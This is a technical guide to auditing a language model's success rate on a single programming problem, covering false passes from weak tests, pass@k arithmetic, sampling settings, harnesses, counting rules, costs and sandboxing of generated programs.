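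Passes therefore fall from 15 to 12 out of 20, and the estimate of p falls from 0.75 to 0.60. The auditor counts the three programs as failures because the problem statement sets no maximum length for the list, so a solver could expect long lists. Stating the maximum, as contest problems usually do, would make it clearer whether such programs should count as failures.

Zhou and colleagues tested such a combination by grading about 196,000 human submissions to 7,538 contest problems and comparing the results with the official verdicts. AutoCode's tests accepted 3.7% of the wrong programs, compared with 7.7% to 12.1% for the tests in four earlier datasets. AutoCode's tests also rejected 14.1% of the correct programs, compared with 25.8% to 46.3% for the earlier datasets. Zhou and colleagues attribute many of these false rejections to illegal inputs, which is another reason to build the validator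 first.

They also removed one kind of test at a time, using a separate set of 720 recent problems. The full suite accepted 1.3% of wrong programs. That rose to 1.7% without the exhaustive small cases, 1.6% without the random and extreme inputs, and 1.4% without the tests for slow programs, with margins of error of about 0.2 points. The differences are small, probably because most wrong programs fail more than one kind of test. Each kind can still matter for an individual problem, as the three slow meeting-room programs show.

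### Tests aimed at particular wrong programs

General tests still miss bugs that depend on a program's own shortcuts. CodeHacker, a system built around a language model, looks for these bugs by reading a specific program and searching for an input that breaks it. It can run the program on small inputs to check for a suspected bug, then write code that generates a larger input to trigger it. Some programs use hashing, which compares long pieces of data by short numerical fingerprints. A separate module attacks these programs by building different inputs with the same fingerprint. An attack counts only if the input is legal and a trusted solution handles it correctly.

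Shi and colleagues applied this to 2,000 contest problems, half of which needed custom checkers. The share of wrong programs that the tests rejected rose from 85.7% to 96.3% on the ordinary problems, and from 84.0% to 96.1% on those that needed custom checkers. The share of correct programs accepted fell by about 0.2 percentage points in each group. The gain may be smaller on new programs, because the system designed its attacks around known wrong submissions to the same problems.

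An auditor can use the same approach on the candidates that passed, asking a strong model to break each one. Deng and colleagues tested this on 1,046 programs that had passed a Chinese contest site's standard tests before a person found a breaking input for each. Claude Opus 4.8 found one for 67% of them, so a failed search is only weak evidence that a program is correct.

An auditor can also measure a suite with mutants, which are deliberately broken versions of the reference solution. *TestSuiteBench* (2026) defines the mutation score as the fraction of mutants that a suite catches, and counts only tests that the reference passes. Without that rule, a test that fails every program would earn a perfect score. For the meeting-room problem, useful mutants would process start times before end times, ignore the last meeting, or return 1 for an empty list. If a mutant passes every test, the auditor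 can see from its bug which test to add.

### Coding agents as auditors of official suites

*Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (Xie, Xie and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether ordinary coding agents could find errors that official contest test suites miss. The researchers gave five agents the statement and one correct solution for each of 106 AtCoder problems. The agents saw neither the official tests nor the programs under audit, and each could submit up to 50 test inputs per problem. The researchers then ran these tests on 20,375 C++ programs that AtCoder had accepted.

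A failed test counted as a bug only if a validator confirmed that the input was legal. The expected output came from eight accepted programs by different people, with brute-force solutions to settle disagreements. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.4, produced 729 reproducible flags. The researchers withdrew 125 of them, 123 of which concerned a single problem, because a larger group of accepted programs agreed with the flagged program. Even eight accepted programs can therefore be a poor guide to the right answer. The researchers also removed 15 flags caused by rounding.

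This left 589 wrong programs that AtCoder had accepted, or 2.9% of those audited, spread over 74 problems. All five agents together found 906. The validators eliminated another 1,094 programs that had failed only on illegal inputs. People reviewed a sample of 203 findings and overturned none, so the evidence that these programs are wrong is strong. The total is a minimum, and it covers only the first 200 accepted programs per problem.

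The official suites were still slightly better overall, catching 93.6% of the bugs in programs that AtCoder had rejected, compared with 91.9% to 93.2% for the agents' tests. These figures exclude programs that were only too slow. The same number of random tests scored 10.9 points below the official suites. Codex's tests missed 1,136 programs that the official tests caught, so an auditor who has an official suite should add an agent's tests to it rather than replace it.

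Most auditors have no official test suite. For that case, the researchers collected 596 model-written programs that passed the public examples of 41 recent Codeforces problems, and found logic bugs in at least 63 of them. An agent's tests caught 95.2% of the 63, and tests from the best earlier method caught 80.9%. Both figures overstate the true catch rates, because the 63 include only programs whose bugs were found by at least one of the compared methods.

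Letting the model run its tests seems to help it catch more wrong programs. In a related comparison using one model, an agent with tools caught 90.3% of the wrong programs, while tests written in a single reply caught 66.5%. The two setups used different amounts of computation, which may explain part of the gap.

These results may not apply to every kind of problem. Xie and colleagues excluded slow programs and problems with several valid answers, where tests are often weakest. *TestSuiteBench* finds that agents struggle to write strong test suites for whole programs from specifications with a median length of 5,000 words. A short, self-contained problem like the meeting-room one is much closer to the contest setting, where agents do well.

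### How far scores fall

EvalPlus, a 2023 project, was an early effort to measure false passes. It expanded the tests for HumanEval and MBPP by having ChatGPT suggest inputs and then automatically altering them to produce many more. According to *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026), this added about 764 tests per HumanEval exercise. For MBPP, the average rose from 3.1 tests per exercise to 105.4. Both benchmarks are now too easy to distinguish between strong models. *An Iterative Test-and-Repair Framework for Competitive Code Generation* (2026) leaves them out because modern models solve nearly every exercise on the first attempt.

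The same weakness appears on harder problems. Wang and colleagues graded programs for OJBench with increasing numbers of tests and found that every model's score fell, including those of strong models at the time such as o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Adding tests can't raise a score, but the drops show that every model had written some wrong programs that passed a small suite.

Shi and colleagues found that CodeHacker's tests lowered pass@1 by 1.7 points (from 83.3% to 81.6%) for DeepSeek V3.2 and by 3.5 points (from 51.0% to 47.5%) for Qwen3-32B without extended reasoning, the weakest model tested. GPT-5-Mini and Gemini 3.0 Flash swapped places in the ranking, but this means little because only 0.2 points separated them both before and after.

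Even when scores drop by only two or three points on average, the error on a single problem may be large. In the invented audit, one new test lowered the score by 15 points. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends regrading every stored program whenever the tests become stricter and recalculating pass@k from the new results.

### What false passes do to pass@k

Suppose that an attempt is correct with probability s and is a false pass with probability f, and that the tests reject no correct programs. The chance that an attempt passes is then s + f, and the chance that it fails is 1 − s − f. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − s − f)^k. The measured value of pass@k is therefore

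1 − (1 − s − f)^k,

while the true value is 1 − (1 − s)^k.

With s = 0, f = 0.02 and k = 50, the measured value is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. A problem that the model never solves thus looks like one that it usually solves within 50 attempts. The table shows the effect of the same 2% false-pass rate on problems of different difficulty, with the true value first and the measured value second:

| Chance of a correct attempt (s) | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@50 |
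|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% → 2% | 0% → 18% | 0% → 64% |
| 0.01 | 1% → 3% | 10% → 26% | 39% → 78% |
| 0.30 | 30% → 32% | 97% → 98% | 100% → 100% |

The error is small for a problem the model often solves and large for one it rarely solves. Unfortunately, people also tend to allow many attempts on hard problems.

Taking more attempts doesn't make a passing program more likely to be correct either. If someone samples until a program passes, the chance that it is correct is s / (s + f), however many attempts that takes. In the invented audit, the estimates under the old tests are s = 0.60 and f = 0.15, so one in five passing programs was wrong.

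Stroebl and colleagues studied this limit in 2024, when many researchers hoped that weak models could match strong ones by trying repeatedly. They generated at least 200 programs per HumanEval exercise with each model, kept those that passed the original tests, and checked them with the EvalPlus tests. Weaker models produced false passes at higher rates. For some of them, a program that passed the original tests was still less likely to be correct than a single attempt by OpenAI's GPT-4o, so no number of retries could close the gap.

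They also calculated how many attempts are worthwhile if accepting a wrong program does harm. When that harm was four times the benefit of a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown. Models solve the easy exercises within a few attempts, so further attempts mostly add passes on hard exercises, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong.

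Stroebl and colleagues note that a subset of exercises with poor tests accounts for most of the effect. This means that f may be close to zero on one problem and very high on the next, so a benchmark's average false-pass rate is of little use for auditing a single problem.

### Estimating the false-pass rate on one problem

A July 2026 experiment offers a way to find programming problems whose tests are poor, using few resources. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small language models on 250 MBPP exercises by rewarding programs that passed the tests. One group of models was trained with the original tests and another with the much larger EvalPlus set. Zhang preregistered the main analyses, fixing the hypotheses and methods before the results were known.

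Before training, Zhang sampled 16 programs per exercise and calculated what fraction of those passing the original tests failed the larger set. This fraction closely predicted where apparent false passes would occur during training, with a rank correlation of 0.80 (1 would mean an identical ordering). About two thirds of the exercises had no apparent false passes in the initial samples. On training exercises that had some, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the larger set, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

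An auditor could do the same with the candidates already saved, but finding no false passes among a few passing programs proves little. Zhang calculates that if four programs pass and none of them is wrong, the true share of false passes could still be as high as 60%.

A program can fail the larger suite and still be correct. Zhang examined all 2,821 apparent false passes from the main set of training runs and could confirm only 47.57% as wrong. The others failed because the new tests rejected correct code, used illegal inputs, required an arbitrary convention or ran into resource limits. The confirmed share was 68.84% under the first version of the review rules and fell as the review uncovered more faults in the tests. An auditor who subtracted every new failure from the score could therefore remove correct programs along with the false passes. The three slow meeting-room programs are safe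 to subtract because the auditor knows why each one failed.

Models trained with the larger set of tests scored 0.20 points higher on other exercises than models trained with the smaller set, and the analysis ruled out a difference of 1.5 points or more. This finding applies to small models and short training runs. False passes still matter in an audit, because the pass rate is the result.

### Requirements that no test checks

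Programs that pass the tests can still break explicit instructions, as some did in the functional programming homework. He, Wang and colleagues measured this in *SWE-Gate* (September 2026), using 303 repair tasks from 75 open-source Python projects. Each task combines a bug report with an additional requirement based on a real code review. In one task, the program must raise an error for an unsupported data type and name that type in the error message. Separate tests check the repair and the additional requirement.

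The agents received both the bug report and the requirement. Across four models, 644 repairs passed the functional tests, but 221 (34%) broke the requirement. The rate was 29.5% for the strongest model, GPT-5.5, and 53.6% for the weakest, GPT-4o-mini. If the hidden tests had covered only the bug, all 221 would have been false passes.

Giving agents the requirement raised the number of repairs that passed both sets of tests from 360 to 423, but many agents still violated it. Missing information was therefore only part of the problem, unlike in the cases of unstated requirements discussed earlier.

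A third is probably too high for ordinary problems. He and colleagues built every task so that a natural repair could fix the bug and still break the requirement, and each model made only one attempt per task. The result is still a good reason to go through the statement line by line and check that each requirement has a test. For example, if the meeting-room statement also required the program to leave the input list unchanged, a suite that checked only the number of rooms would miss a violation. The auditor would need a test that compares the list before and after the call, using meetings that are not already in order.

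## Sampling candidate solutions from the model

Once the statement and the tests are sound, the auditor can collect the candidates. The fraction that pass is a good estimate of p only if the attempts are independent and the configuration stays the same.

### What makes attempts independent

Attempts are independent when the model starts each one in a fresh context with the same prompt and has no access to earlier attempts or their verdicts. Each attempt then has the same chance of passing regardless of how the others turned out, like repeated tosses of one biased coin.

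Independent attempts can still look alike. Haing and colleagues sampled five programs per problem from Claude Sonnet 4.6, using prompts that deliberately left out some requirements. On 45 of 47 problems, the programs that passed the stated test either all broke an unstated requirement or all met every one. The model seems to interpret such a prompt the same way nearly every time, so its chance of meeting a problem's unstated requirements is close to 0 or 1. Twenty attempts would measure that chance well but would not provide twenty different ideas.

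Cached replies break independence between samples. Some software stores the reply to a prompt and returns it when the same prompt arrives again, so twenty requests yield twenty copies of one program. If the model's chance of solving the problem, p, is 0.6, such an audit reports 100% six times in ten and 0% otherwise. Prompt caching doesn't break independence. As Anthropic's *Pricing* explains, it reuses the processed prompt to save money, and the model still writes a new reply each time.

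Agents can also leave behind files that a later attempt might find. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes deleting the agents' containers (the isolated environments they work in) with every batch of runs, partly to prevent this.

Selective retries are harder to spot because they look like routine maintenance. In a comparison of harnesses described below, Dan and colleagues repeated any attempt that timed out or hit an infrastructure fault without passing, and counted the second result. This rule could only raise scores, because a repeat never replaced a pass. Suppose p is 0.60 and a fifth of all attempts time out without passing. If the auditor repeats each of these once, with the same chance of success, the score rises to 0.60 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.72. Repeating every failure once would give 0.84, which is pass@2 reported as pass@1. Dan and colleagues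 applied their rule to every model and harness, so it probably affects their comparison less than the individual scores.

Giving the model feedback from the hidden tests changes what the audit measures, and it doesn't always help the model solve more problems. *InteractBench* (Li, Shen et al., 2026) tested models on 322 contest problems where the program must query a judging program to get hidden information. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 solved 70.5% of the problems when given five independent attempts at each. It solved 67.7% when it instead revised one program over up to five rounds, with execution feedback after each failure. The four other setups tested also did worse with feedback than with independent attempts. The revisions fixed many compile errors and badly formatted outputs, but wrong answers made up most of the remaining failures.

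An auditor may still want to study revision, for instance because students can paste a website's error messages back into a chat. The whole conversation then counts as one attempt, so the auditor has to start a new conversation for each attempt.

### Prompt and output format

The prompt usually adds a few instructions to the problem statement. Li and colleagues asked for only a complete program in a single code block, and reminded the model to send its output to the judge after every query. They kept these instructions short so that the wording would influence the results less.

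They also tried adding a code template for the exchange with the judge. In Python, the template raised DeepSeek-V3.2's pass@1 from 6.0% to 13.1%, mainly by preventing programs that hung. With reasoning turned on, adding the template was followed by a drop in the same model's pass@1 from 30.9% to 28.9%, and GPT-5.2's score hardly changed. A template can therefore help a model that has trouble with input and output, but may make no difference to other models.

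The programming language mattered about as much. Without the template, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 14.8% in C++, more than twice its Python result, even though Li and colleagues allowed Python programs extra time. An audit of an assignment that requires Python should therefore require Python solutions from the model.

### Temperature

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one), and the temperature setting adjusts those probabilities before the software picks a token. At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most likely token, so repeated attempts are nearly identical and an auditor learns little more from twenty than from one. Higher temperatures increase the chance of picking unlikely tokens.

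In 2021 Chen and colleagues found that the best temperature depends on k. For a version of Codex with 679 million parameters, 0.2 was best for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100. They explained that higher temperatures produce more varied programs, and pass@100 counts a problem as solved if any one of 100 programs works.

This trade-off comes from averaging over many problems. Suppose, with invented figures, that a low temperature gives p = 0.9 on an easy problem and 0 on a hard one, while a high temperature gives 0.7 and 0.05. The average pass@1 is better at the low temperature (0.45 against 0.375). The average pass@100 is better at the high temperature (about 0.997 against 0.5), because 100 attempts at the hard problem, each with a 0.05 chance of success, almost always include a success. On a single problem, however, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k, which rises with p for every k. The temperature that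 gives the highest p is therefore also best for pass@10 and pass@100, so an auditor of a single problem faces no trade-off.

With many current reasoning models, the auditor cannot choose the temperature. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells users to leave the temperature unset, and some values return an error. For the previous version, AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* lists 1.0 as the only permitted value. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells users to remove the setting unless reasoning is off. Users can turn reasoning off in GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not in GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can still set its temperature.

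A request can also succeed without the setting having any effect. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models, and its *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the service silently ignores temperature for that model. An auditor who requests a temperature of 0.5 and records it in the report would be reporting a setting that was never applied.

Recent evaluations offer little evidence on how much temperature still matters. Li and colleagues used 0.8 throughout, while Haing and colleagues used the default of 1.0 and list the single temperature among their study's limitations. The default is the sensible choice for auditing a current model, since most users will get it too.

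### Reasoning effort and limits

Reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, is now the main setting to choose. On InteractBench, reasoning raised DeepSeek-V3.2's pass@1 from 14.8% to 33.2%. In some cases, though, reasoning lowers the score. Li and colleagues also made an easier version of 150 problems by giving programs the hidden data at the start, and on these the small model Qwen3-14B scored 18.0% without reasoning and 9.3% with it.

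Claude Fable 5.2 runs at high effort by default and Claude Opus 5.5 at medium, so an auditor who compares them without setting the effort level varies both the model and the effort. Prompt wording is a poor substitute for the setting. In Anthropic's tests with effort set to medium or above, Fable 5.2 still reasoned when the prompt asked for a direct answer.

The reasoning also counts toward the limit on a reply's length, so a low limit can end the reply before the first line of code. Haing and colleagues allowed 1,024 tokens, or very roughly 770 English words. That was evidently enough for the short functions they wanted, since both of their models passed more than 92% of the stated tests, but a reasoning model could use all 1,024 tokens before writing any code.

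Time limits can cut agents off in a similar way. In the harness comparison by Dan and colleagues, the median failed run produced 1.6 to 2.0 times as many tokens as the median successful run by the same model in the same harness. Long runs are therefore more likely to fail than short ones, but many still succeed, so a tight limit can stop runs that would have passed.

### A single reply or an agent

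An agent may run and revise its program many times before it finishes. These revisions count as one attempt as long as the agent checks them using only the public examples and tests it writes itself.

Letting an agent run code seems to help mainly when it tests its code after the last edit. Dan and colleagues found that the odds of success were roughly twice as high with such a test for all three models they compared, holding the harness, programming language and run length constant. However, the comparison is observational, and an agent may be more likely to reach a final test when its solution is already nearly right.

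The main purpose of that study was to measure how much the harness itself matters. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on the 642 tasks of their repaired SWE-Bench Pro, each under three harnesses. One, mini-swe-agent, offers only a command line and stops any command after 30 seconds. The other two, Pi and OpenCode, add tools for reading, searching and editing files, and set no time limit on commands. The percentages of tasks solved were:

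| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 | 7.5 |

The spreads come from unrounded scores. For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only one of the six pairs of harnesses differed by more than chance could easily explain. Inkling clearly did worse under Pi.

The task accounted for 32% of the variation in whether runs passed or failed, the model for 2.7%, the harness for 0.3%, and particular pairings of model and harness for 0.4%. The remaining 65% was variation between runs on the same task.

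The harness may still matter for a given problem, despite the 0.3%. Each model attempted each task only once per harness, so the 65% includes both luck and consistent effects, such as a task that one harness always handles badly. These effects can cancel out in an average. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks under mini-swe-agent that it failed under Pi, and 21 the other way round, so its overall scores differed by less than one point. Only repeated attempts at the same task under each harness would show how many of those 36 differences were luck.

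The figures from CAIS suggest that the harness can affect even average scores. On the original SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.4 solved 50.5% of the tasks in a harness with only a command line and 54.7% in Codex, OpenAI's harness. The smaller GPT-5.4 nano showed a larger difference, solving 37.4% and 52.1%. One likely reason these results differ from Dan and colleagues' is that most of the scores in their study were near 100%, which left little room for a harness to help. OpenAI's models may also work particularly well with OpenAI's harness.

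### Typical use or best effort

The auditor can choose these settings to imitate a typical user or to try to get the best result the model can produce. To imitate a typical user, the auditor might paste the problem statement into the product that most students have, leave every setting at its default and accept the first reply. This estimates how often someone who makes little effort would get a working program. To get the best result, the auditor might use the highest reasoning effort, let the model run code and improve the prompt. This is a better test of whether the model can solve the problem at all.

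An employer worried about determined applicants needs the best-effort score, as does a benchmark builder who suspects a problem is broken. A teacher deciding whether homework still makes most students practice may learn more from the score under typical use. A high best-effort score shows that the model can solve the problem, but a low one doesn't prove that it can't, because the auditor may have missed a setup that works.

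Comparing models is also difficult because the same harness does not suit every model equally well. CAIS chose a uniform command-line harness for fairness, although this disadvantaged the GPT models. It did not appear to hurt Claude Opus 4.6, which solved 56.7% of tasks, compared with the 53.4% that Anthropic had reported. In their main results, Dan and colleagues ran most Claude and GPT models in their developers' own harnesses and attributed each score to the combination of model, effort and harness. Attributing scores this way is also more accurate when auditing a single problem.

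Reporting the best result from several setups can overestimate p. Suppose an auditor tries five setups with 20 attempts each, and every setup has a true p of 0.60. Each setup is expected to pass 12 times, but the best of the five will average about 14.5 passes because choosing the highest score also selects for luck. An auditor can avoid this by using the trial runs only to choose a setup, then running fresh attempts with it and reporting only those.

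### Refusals, cut-off replies and unreadable code

Some attempts produce no program to test. The model may decline the request, run out of tokens, or return code that the extraction software can't read. GPT-6 Astra may also stop to ask a question, which OpenAI says it is more likely to do than earlier models. A model that asked whether touching meetings can share a room would have found the flaw in the original meeting-room statement, but an automated audit would have scored the attempt as a failure. If nobody will answer questions, the prompt should include an instruction to state the assumption and finish.

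The counting rule can change the result considerably. Suppose the meeting-room audit is rerun and 12 of 20 attempts again produce passing programs. Of the other eight, four produce wrong programs, two run out of tokens and one is a refusal. The eighth contains a correct program, but the model split it into two code blocks and the extraction software reads only the first.

| Counting rule | Score |
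|---|---|
| Every attempt without a readable, passing program fails | 12/20 = 0.60 |
| The same, after repairing the extraction software | 13/20 = 0.65 |
| Only readable programs count | 12/16 = 0.75 |

The 0.75 measures only how often a program is correct when there is one to test. To estimate p, the auditor should count refusals and cut-off replies as failures, because both leave the user without a working program. Rejecting the split program is a false fail, because a person would copy both blocks. The auditor should fix the software and apply it again to all twenty saved replies. If the token limit seems too low, the auditor should raise it and rerun all twenty attempts, since rerunning only the two that ran out would be a selective retry. Failures of the auditor's equipment should be handled separately, because the model never got a fair attempt.

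A model's score can depend heavily on how runs that hit the time limit are graded. Dan and colleagues gave each agent 50 minutes per task and graded whatever code existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash reached the limit in 78 of its 642 runs, and 65 of those passed. It scored 94.9%, but would have scored about 85% if running out of time had counted as failure.

Good records let an auditor apply any of these rules later. According to Anthropic's *Migrating to Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1*, a declined request comes back labeled as a refusal, with a category, so software can count refusals without guessing from the text. Anthropic also offers a setting that sends declined requests to another model, which for Fable 5.2 is Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5. An auditor should leave this setting off, or some of the candidates will come from a model that isn't being audited.

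Compile errors are also worth checking, because faulty extraction can cause them. They made up 20.1% of Claude Opus 4.5's failures on InteractBench, compared with 3.1% of GPT-5.2's. Claude may have written invalid code that often, but reading a few of the programs would show whether extraction was at fault.

### How many attempts, and what they cost

Recent evaluations take few attempts per problem. Li and colleagues took 10, Haing and colleagues took 5, and Dan and colleagues took 1 for each model and harness. Haing and colleagues acknowledge that five attempts allow only six possible scores on a single problem. Twenty attempts give scores in steps of 5 percentage points and 200 give steps of half a point, but chance variation is larger than the step in both cases.

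Companies charge by the token, and they charge more for output than for input. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Claude Opus 5.5 costs half as much. If a single-reply attempt at a short problem uses 1,000 input tokens and 10,000 output tokens, including reasoning, the input costs $0.008 and the output costs $0.40 with Fable 5.2.

Anthropic gives the example of a one-hour agent coding session with 50,000 input tokens, 15,000 output tokens and a running charge of 8 cents. At Opus 5.5's prices, the session costs $0.58. The repository tasks of Dan and colleagues cost more, averaging $2.30 to $3 per task for the systems whose costs they report.

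| Setup | One attempt | 20 attempts | 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2, single reply | $0.41 | $8.16 | $81.60 |
| Opus 5.5, single reply | $0.20 | $4.08 | $40.80 |
| Opus 5.5, single reply, batch price | $0.10 | $2.04 | $20.40 |
| Opus 5.5, one-hour agent session | $0.58 | $11.60 | $116 |
| Agent on a repository task | $2.30–$3 | $46–$60 | $460–$600 |

The batch price includes Anthropic's 50% discount for requests that can wait, which suits an audit because the attempts don't depend on one another. Prompt caching would save very little on single replies, since input is only about 2% of the cost. Almost all of the cost comes from the assumed 10,000 output tokens, so a model that reasons for 30,000 tokens would nearly triple the bill. Hard problems are likely to cost more than easy ones because failed runs tend to be much longer.

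The harness can also affect how many tokens a model uses, even when it hardly affects the pass rate. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task under Pi and 2.6 million under mini-swe-agent, with pass rates only 1.6 points apart. GLM-5.3 used about 3.6 million under all three harnesses.

For a short problem, even 200 single replies usually cost less than having an engineer review the problem carefully. An auditor with a limited budget would do better to save on the model's tokens than on checking the statement and tests. Agents working on large tasks cost enough that an auditor can run 20 attempts first, then use the results to decide whether another 180 are worth paying for. Making all the attempts within a short period reduces the risk that the company changes the model partway through.

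## Running the candidates in isolation

The auditor now has to run all twenty saved candidates, which are programs nobody has read. Isolation protects the host (the computer running the audit and anything connected to it) from these programs. It also keeps them from interfering with the verdict, so that a candidate passes only if its answers are right.

Chen and colleagues built a sandbox for HumanEval in 2021 to protect the host machine. Generated programs are often wrong, and Codex was trained on code from GitHub, which contains some malicious programs. The sandbox had to keep a program from changing the host, remaining on it after the run, reading sensitive data or sending data elsewhere. With a problem as small as the meeting-room one, accidents are much more likely than attacks. The same precautions deal with these accidents, such as a candidate looping forever or filling the memory.

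The verdict is most at risk of being wrong when the model works as an agent, because an agent can look things up and change its environment before grading begins.

### One candidate from start to finish

Suppose the next meeting-room candidate is a Python program that reads a list of meetings and prints the number of rooms. The auditor starts a fresh environment for it, so nothing an earlier candidate left behind can affect it. The environment is created from an image, which is a saved copy of Python, any libraries and the operating system's files. It has no network connection, since counting rooms doesn't require one. The program runs under a user account without administrator rights and can write only to a temporary folder.

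The auditor can also restrict system calls, the requests a program makes to the kernel (the core of the operating system) to open a file, start another program or send data. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) notes that a trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical installation of Ubuntu Linux needs 224. A filter for the meeting-room program can therefore be stricter than one that has to suit any software.

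Each run also needs limits on the resources it can use. For InteractBench, Li and colleagues ran each program in a Docker container with two processor cores and 4 GB of memory, and enforced these limits with cgroups, a Linux kernel feature that caps what a group of processes can use. They also limited processor time, which counts only the time the processor spends on the program, and set a looser cap on elapsed time. Both are necessary because a program waiting for input that never arrives uses almost no processor time, so a limit on processor time alone might never stop it. Among failed runs, 40.1% for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, and 1.9% for GPT-5.2 hung in this way until the cap on elapsed time ended them. A limit on output is also useful, since a program that prints in an endless loop can fill the disk.

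The tests stay outside the sandbox. A separate grading program sends in the meetings as text and reads the number that comes back, so the expected answer never enters the candidate's environment. Li and colleagues similarly ran the candidate and the judging program as two isolated processes that exchanged only text. When an exercise asks for a function instead of a whole program, a short wrapper can read the input, call the function and print the result. This keeps the function and the tests in separate processes, although loading them into the same one would be the simplest way to test the function.

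The grading program compares the printed number with the expected one, ignoring harmless differences such as an extra blank line. After the last test, it records the verdict and destroys the environment.

Fresh environments take time to start. *Readie* (Sivaraman, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a start time of 17.4 seconds for a container whose image was not yet on the machine, including 15 seconds to download and unpack one set of libraries. Restoring a snapshot, a copy of a container's memory with a large library already loaded, took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. An auditor who runs every candidate from the same image downloads it only once.

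### Choosing a type of sandbox

The lightest option is process isolation, where the candidate runs as an ordinary process on the host under rules that the host's kernel enforces. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a tool that does this without administrator rights. The tool assumes that the kernel has no exploitable flaws. It limits memory use by intercepting a program's requests for memory, and Wang and Zheng concede that cgroups are stronger against a program that deliberately tries to exhaust the machine.

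An ordinary container gives the candidate program its own view of the files, processes and network. The program still uses the host's kernel, so a flaw in the kernel could let it escape the container.

gVisor adds a second kernel. It is a program that handles the candidate's system calls itself and makes only a limited set of calls to the host. The developers of gVisor point out that an attacker would have to break both kernels at once, and that the two share no code. The drawback is that gVisor has to reimplement every kernel feature it offers. A correct candidate that needs a missing feature will fail, so the auditor should first check that the reference solution runs there.

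A small virtual machine gives the candidate its own complete kernel, behind a boundary that the processor helps enforce. Virtual machines typically took seconds to start, which made them awkward for short jobs. Agache and colleagues at Amazon Web Services (AWS) built Firecracker to start one in under 125 milliseconds, with less than 5 MB of extra memory. They did this by leaving out most of the features of a general-purpose system. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with more than 1.4 million in QEMU, the usual choice. According to *SideKernel* (2026), hosted services that run code for AI agents, such as E2B and Vercel Sandbox, now also use Firecracker.

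| Sandbox | Boundary | Approximate start-up | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation (Sandlock) | Rules in the host's kernel | 6 ms | No protection from kernel flaws |
| Ordinary container (Docker) | Separate view of the system, same kernel | 300 ms | Little protection from kernel flaws |
| gVisor | Second kernel, running as a program | 200 ms | Slower system calls, some features missing |
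| Small virtual machine (Firecracker) | Second kernel behind a hardware boundary | 100 ms | Needs hardware support for virtual machines |

The start-up times come from Wang and Zheng and are approximate. For example, gVisor can run under Docker, and it would then start hardly any sooner than Docker alone.

In an audit of one problem, start-up time barely matters if each candidate gets one environment, since twenty environments at 0.3 seconds each take 6 seconds to start. The time adds up only if every test gets its own environment. The meeting-room suite has at least 1,112 tests, so twenty candidates would need more than 22,000 environments. Starting them would take nearly two hours at 0.3 seconds each, or about two minutes at 6 milliseconds each. A sensible compromise is to use a fresh environment for each candidate and a new process for each test.

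Chen and colleagues chose gVisor because containers can share the host's resources, so a malicious program in one might compromise the host. They added firewall rules that blocked every connection except those needed to run the experiment. Five years later, Li and colleagues used Docker containers, which provide weaker isolation, though this matters less on a machine with nothing valuable on it.

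An auditor can get much of the benefit of both virtual machines and containers by renting a virtual machine, running each candidate in a fresh container inside it, and deleting the machine afterwards. AWS originally ran Lambda, its service for running customers' code, in a similar way, using virtual machines to separate customers and containers to separate each customer's programs. The candidates in an audit are like one customer's programs in that the main danger they pose to one another is leftover files.

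Even the strongest of these boundaries does not protect the verdict if the expected outputs are inside it, because a program can reach anything in its sandbox.

### Setting the time limit

Auditors usually derive the time limit from the reference solution. For *PROBE*, a benchmark of contest problems in five programming languages, Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026) time the slowest reference solution on its longest test and multiply by three. They recommend at least three reference solutions per language, so the slowest is probably a fairly ordinary program. An auditor whose only reference is highly optimized may need a larger multiple. *s2n-bignum-bench* (2026), which requires models to write computer-checked proofs, uses different multiples for light and heavy problems.

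Some margin is necessary because a program's running time varies. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of research on the quality of generated code, reports 12% variation from run to run and cites a warning that timings are unreliable when there is little to compute. The auditor should also time the reference in the same sandbox and on the same machine as the candidates, since both affect speed.

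Each language needs its own time limit because the same algorithm generally runs much more slowly in Python than in C++. Suppose a C++ reference takes 0.05 seconds on the large meeting-room test. Tripling that gives a limit of 0.15 seconds, but a Python program using the same algorithm might need 0.4 seconds and fail. Nogueira and colleagues avoid this by timing references in each language, while Li and colleagues relaxed the limits for Python and Java.

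Nogueira and colleagues wanted only to stop endless loops and extremely slow programs. A limit of three times the reference's running time is loose, but it still catches a slow algorithm if the test is large enough. If the Python reference takes 0.4 seconds on the 200,000 overlapping meetings, the limit is 1.2 seconds. At 50 million checks per second, the brute-force method takes more than 13 minutes to make its 40 billion checks. The candidate that searches a growing list of rooms makes about half as many and takes more than 6 minutes. Both would fail even with a limit of 100 times the reference's time, so neither noise nor the choice of multiple affects these verdicts.

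### Verdicts and reruns

A plain pass or fail hides why a program failed, so the grading program should record a more specific verdict. In the invented meeting-room audit, 12 candidates are accepted, 5 give wrong answers and 3 run out of time:

| Verdict | Meaning | Candidates | Run the program again? |
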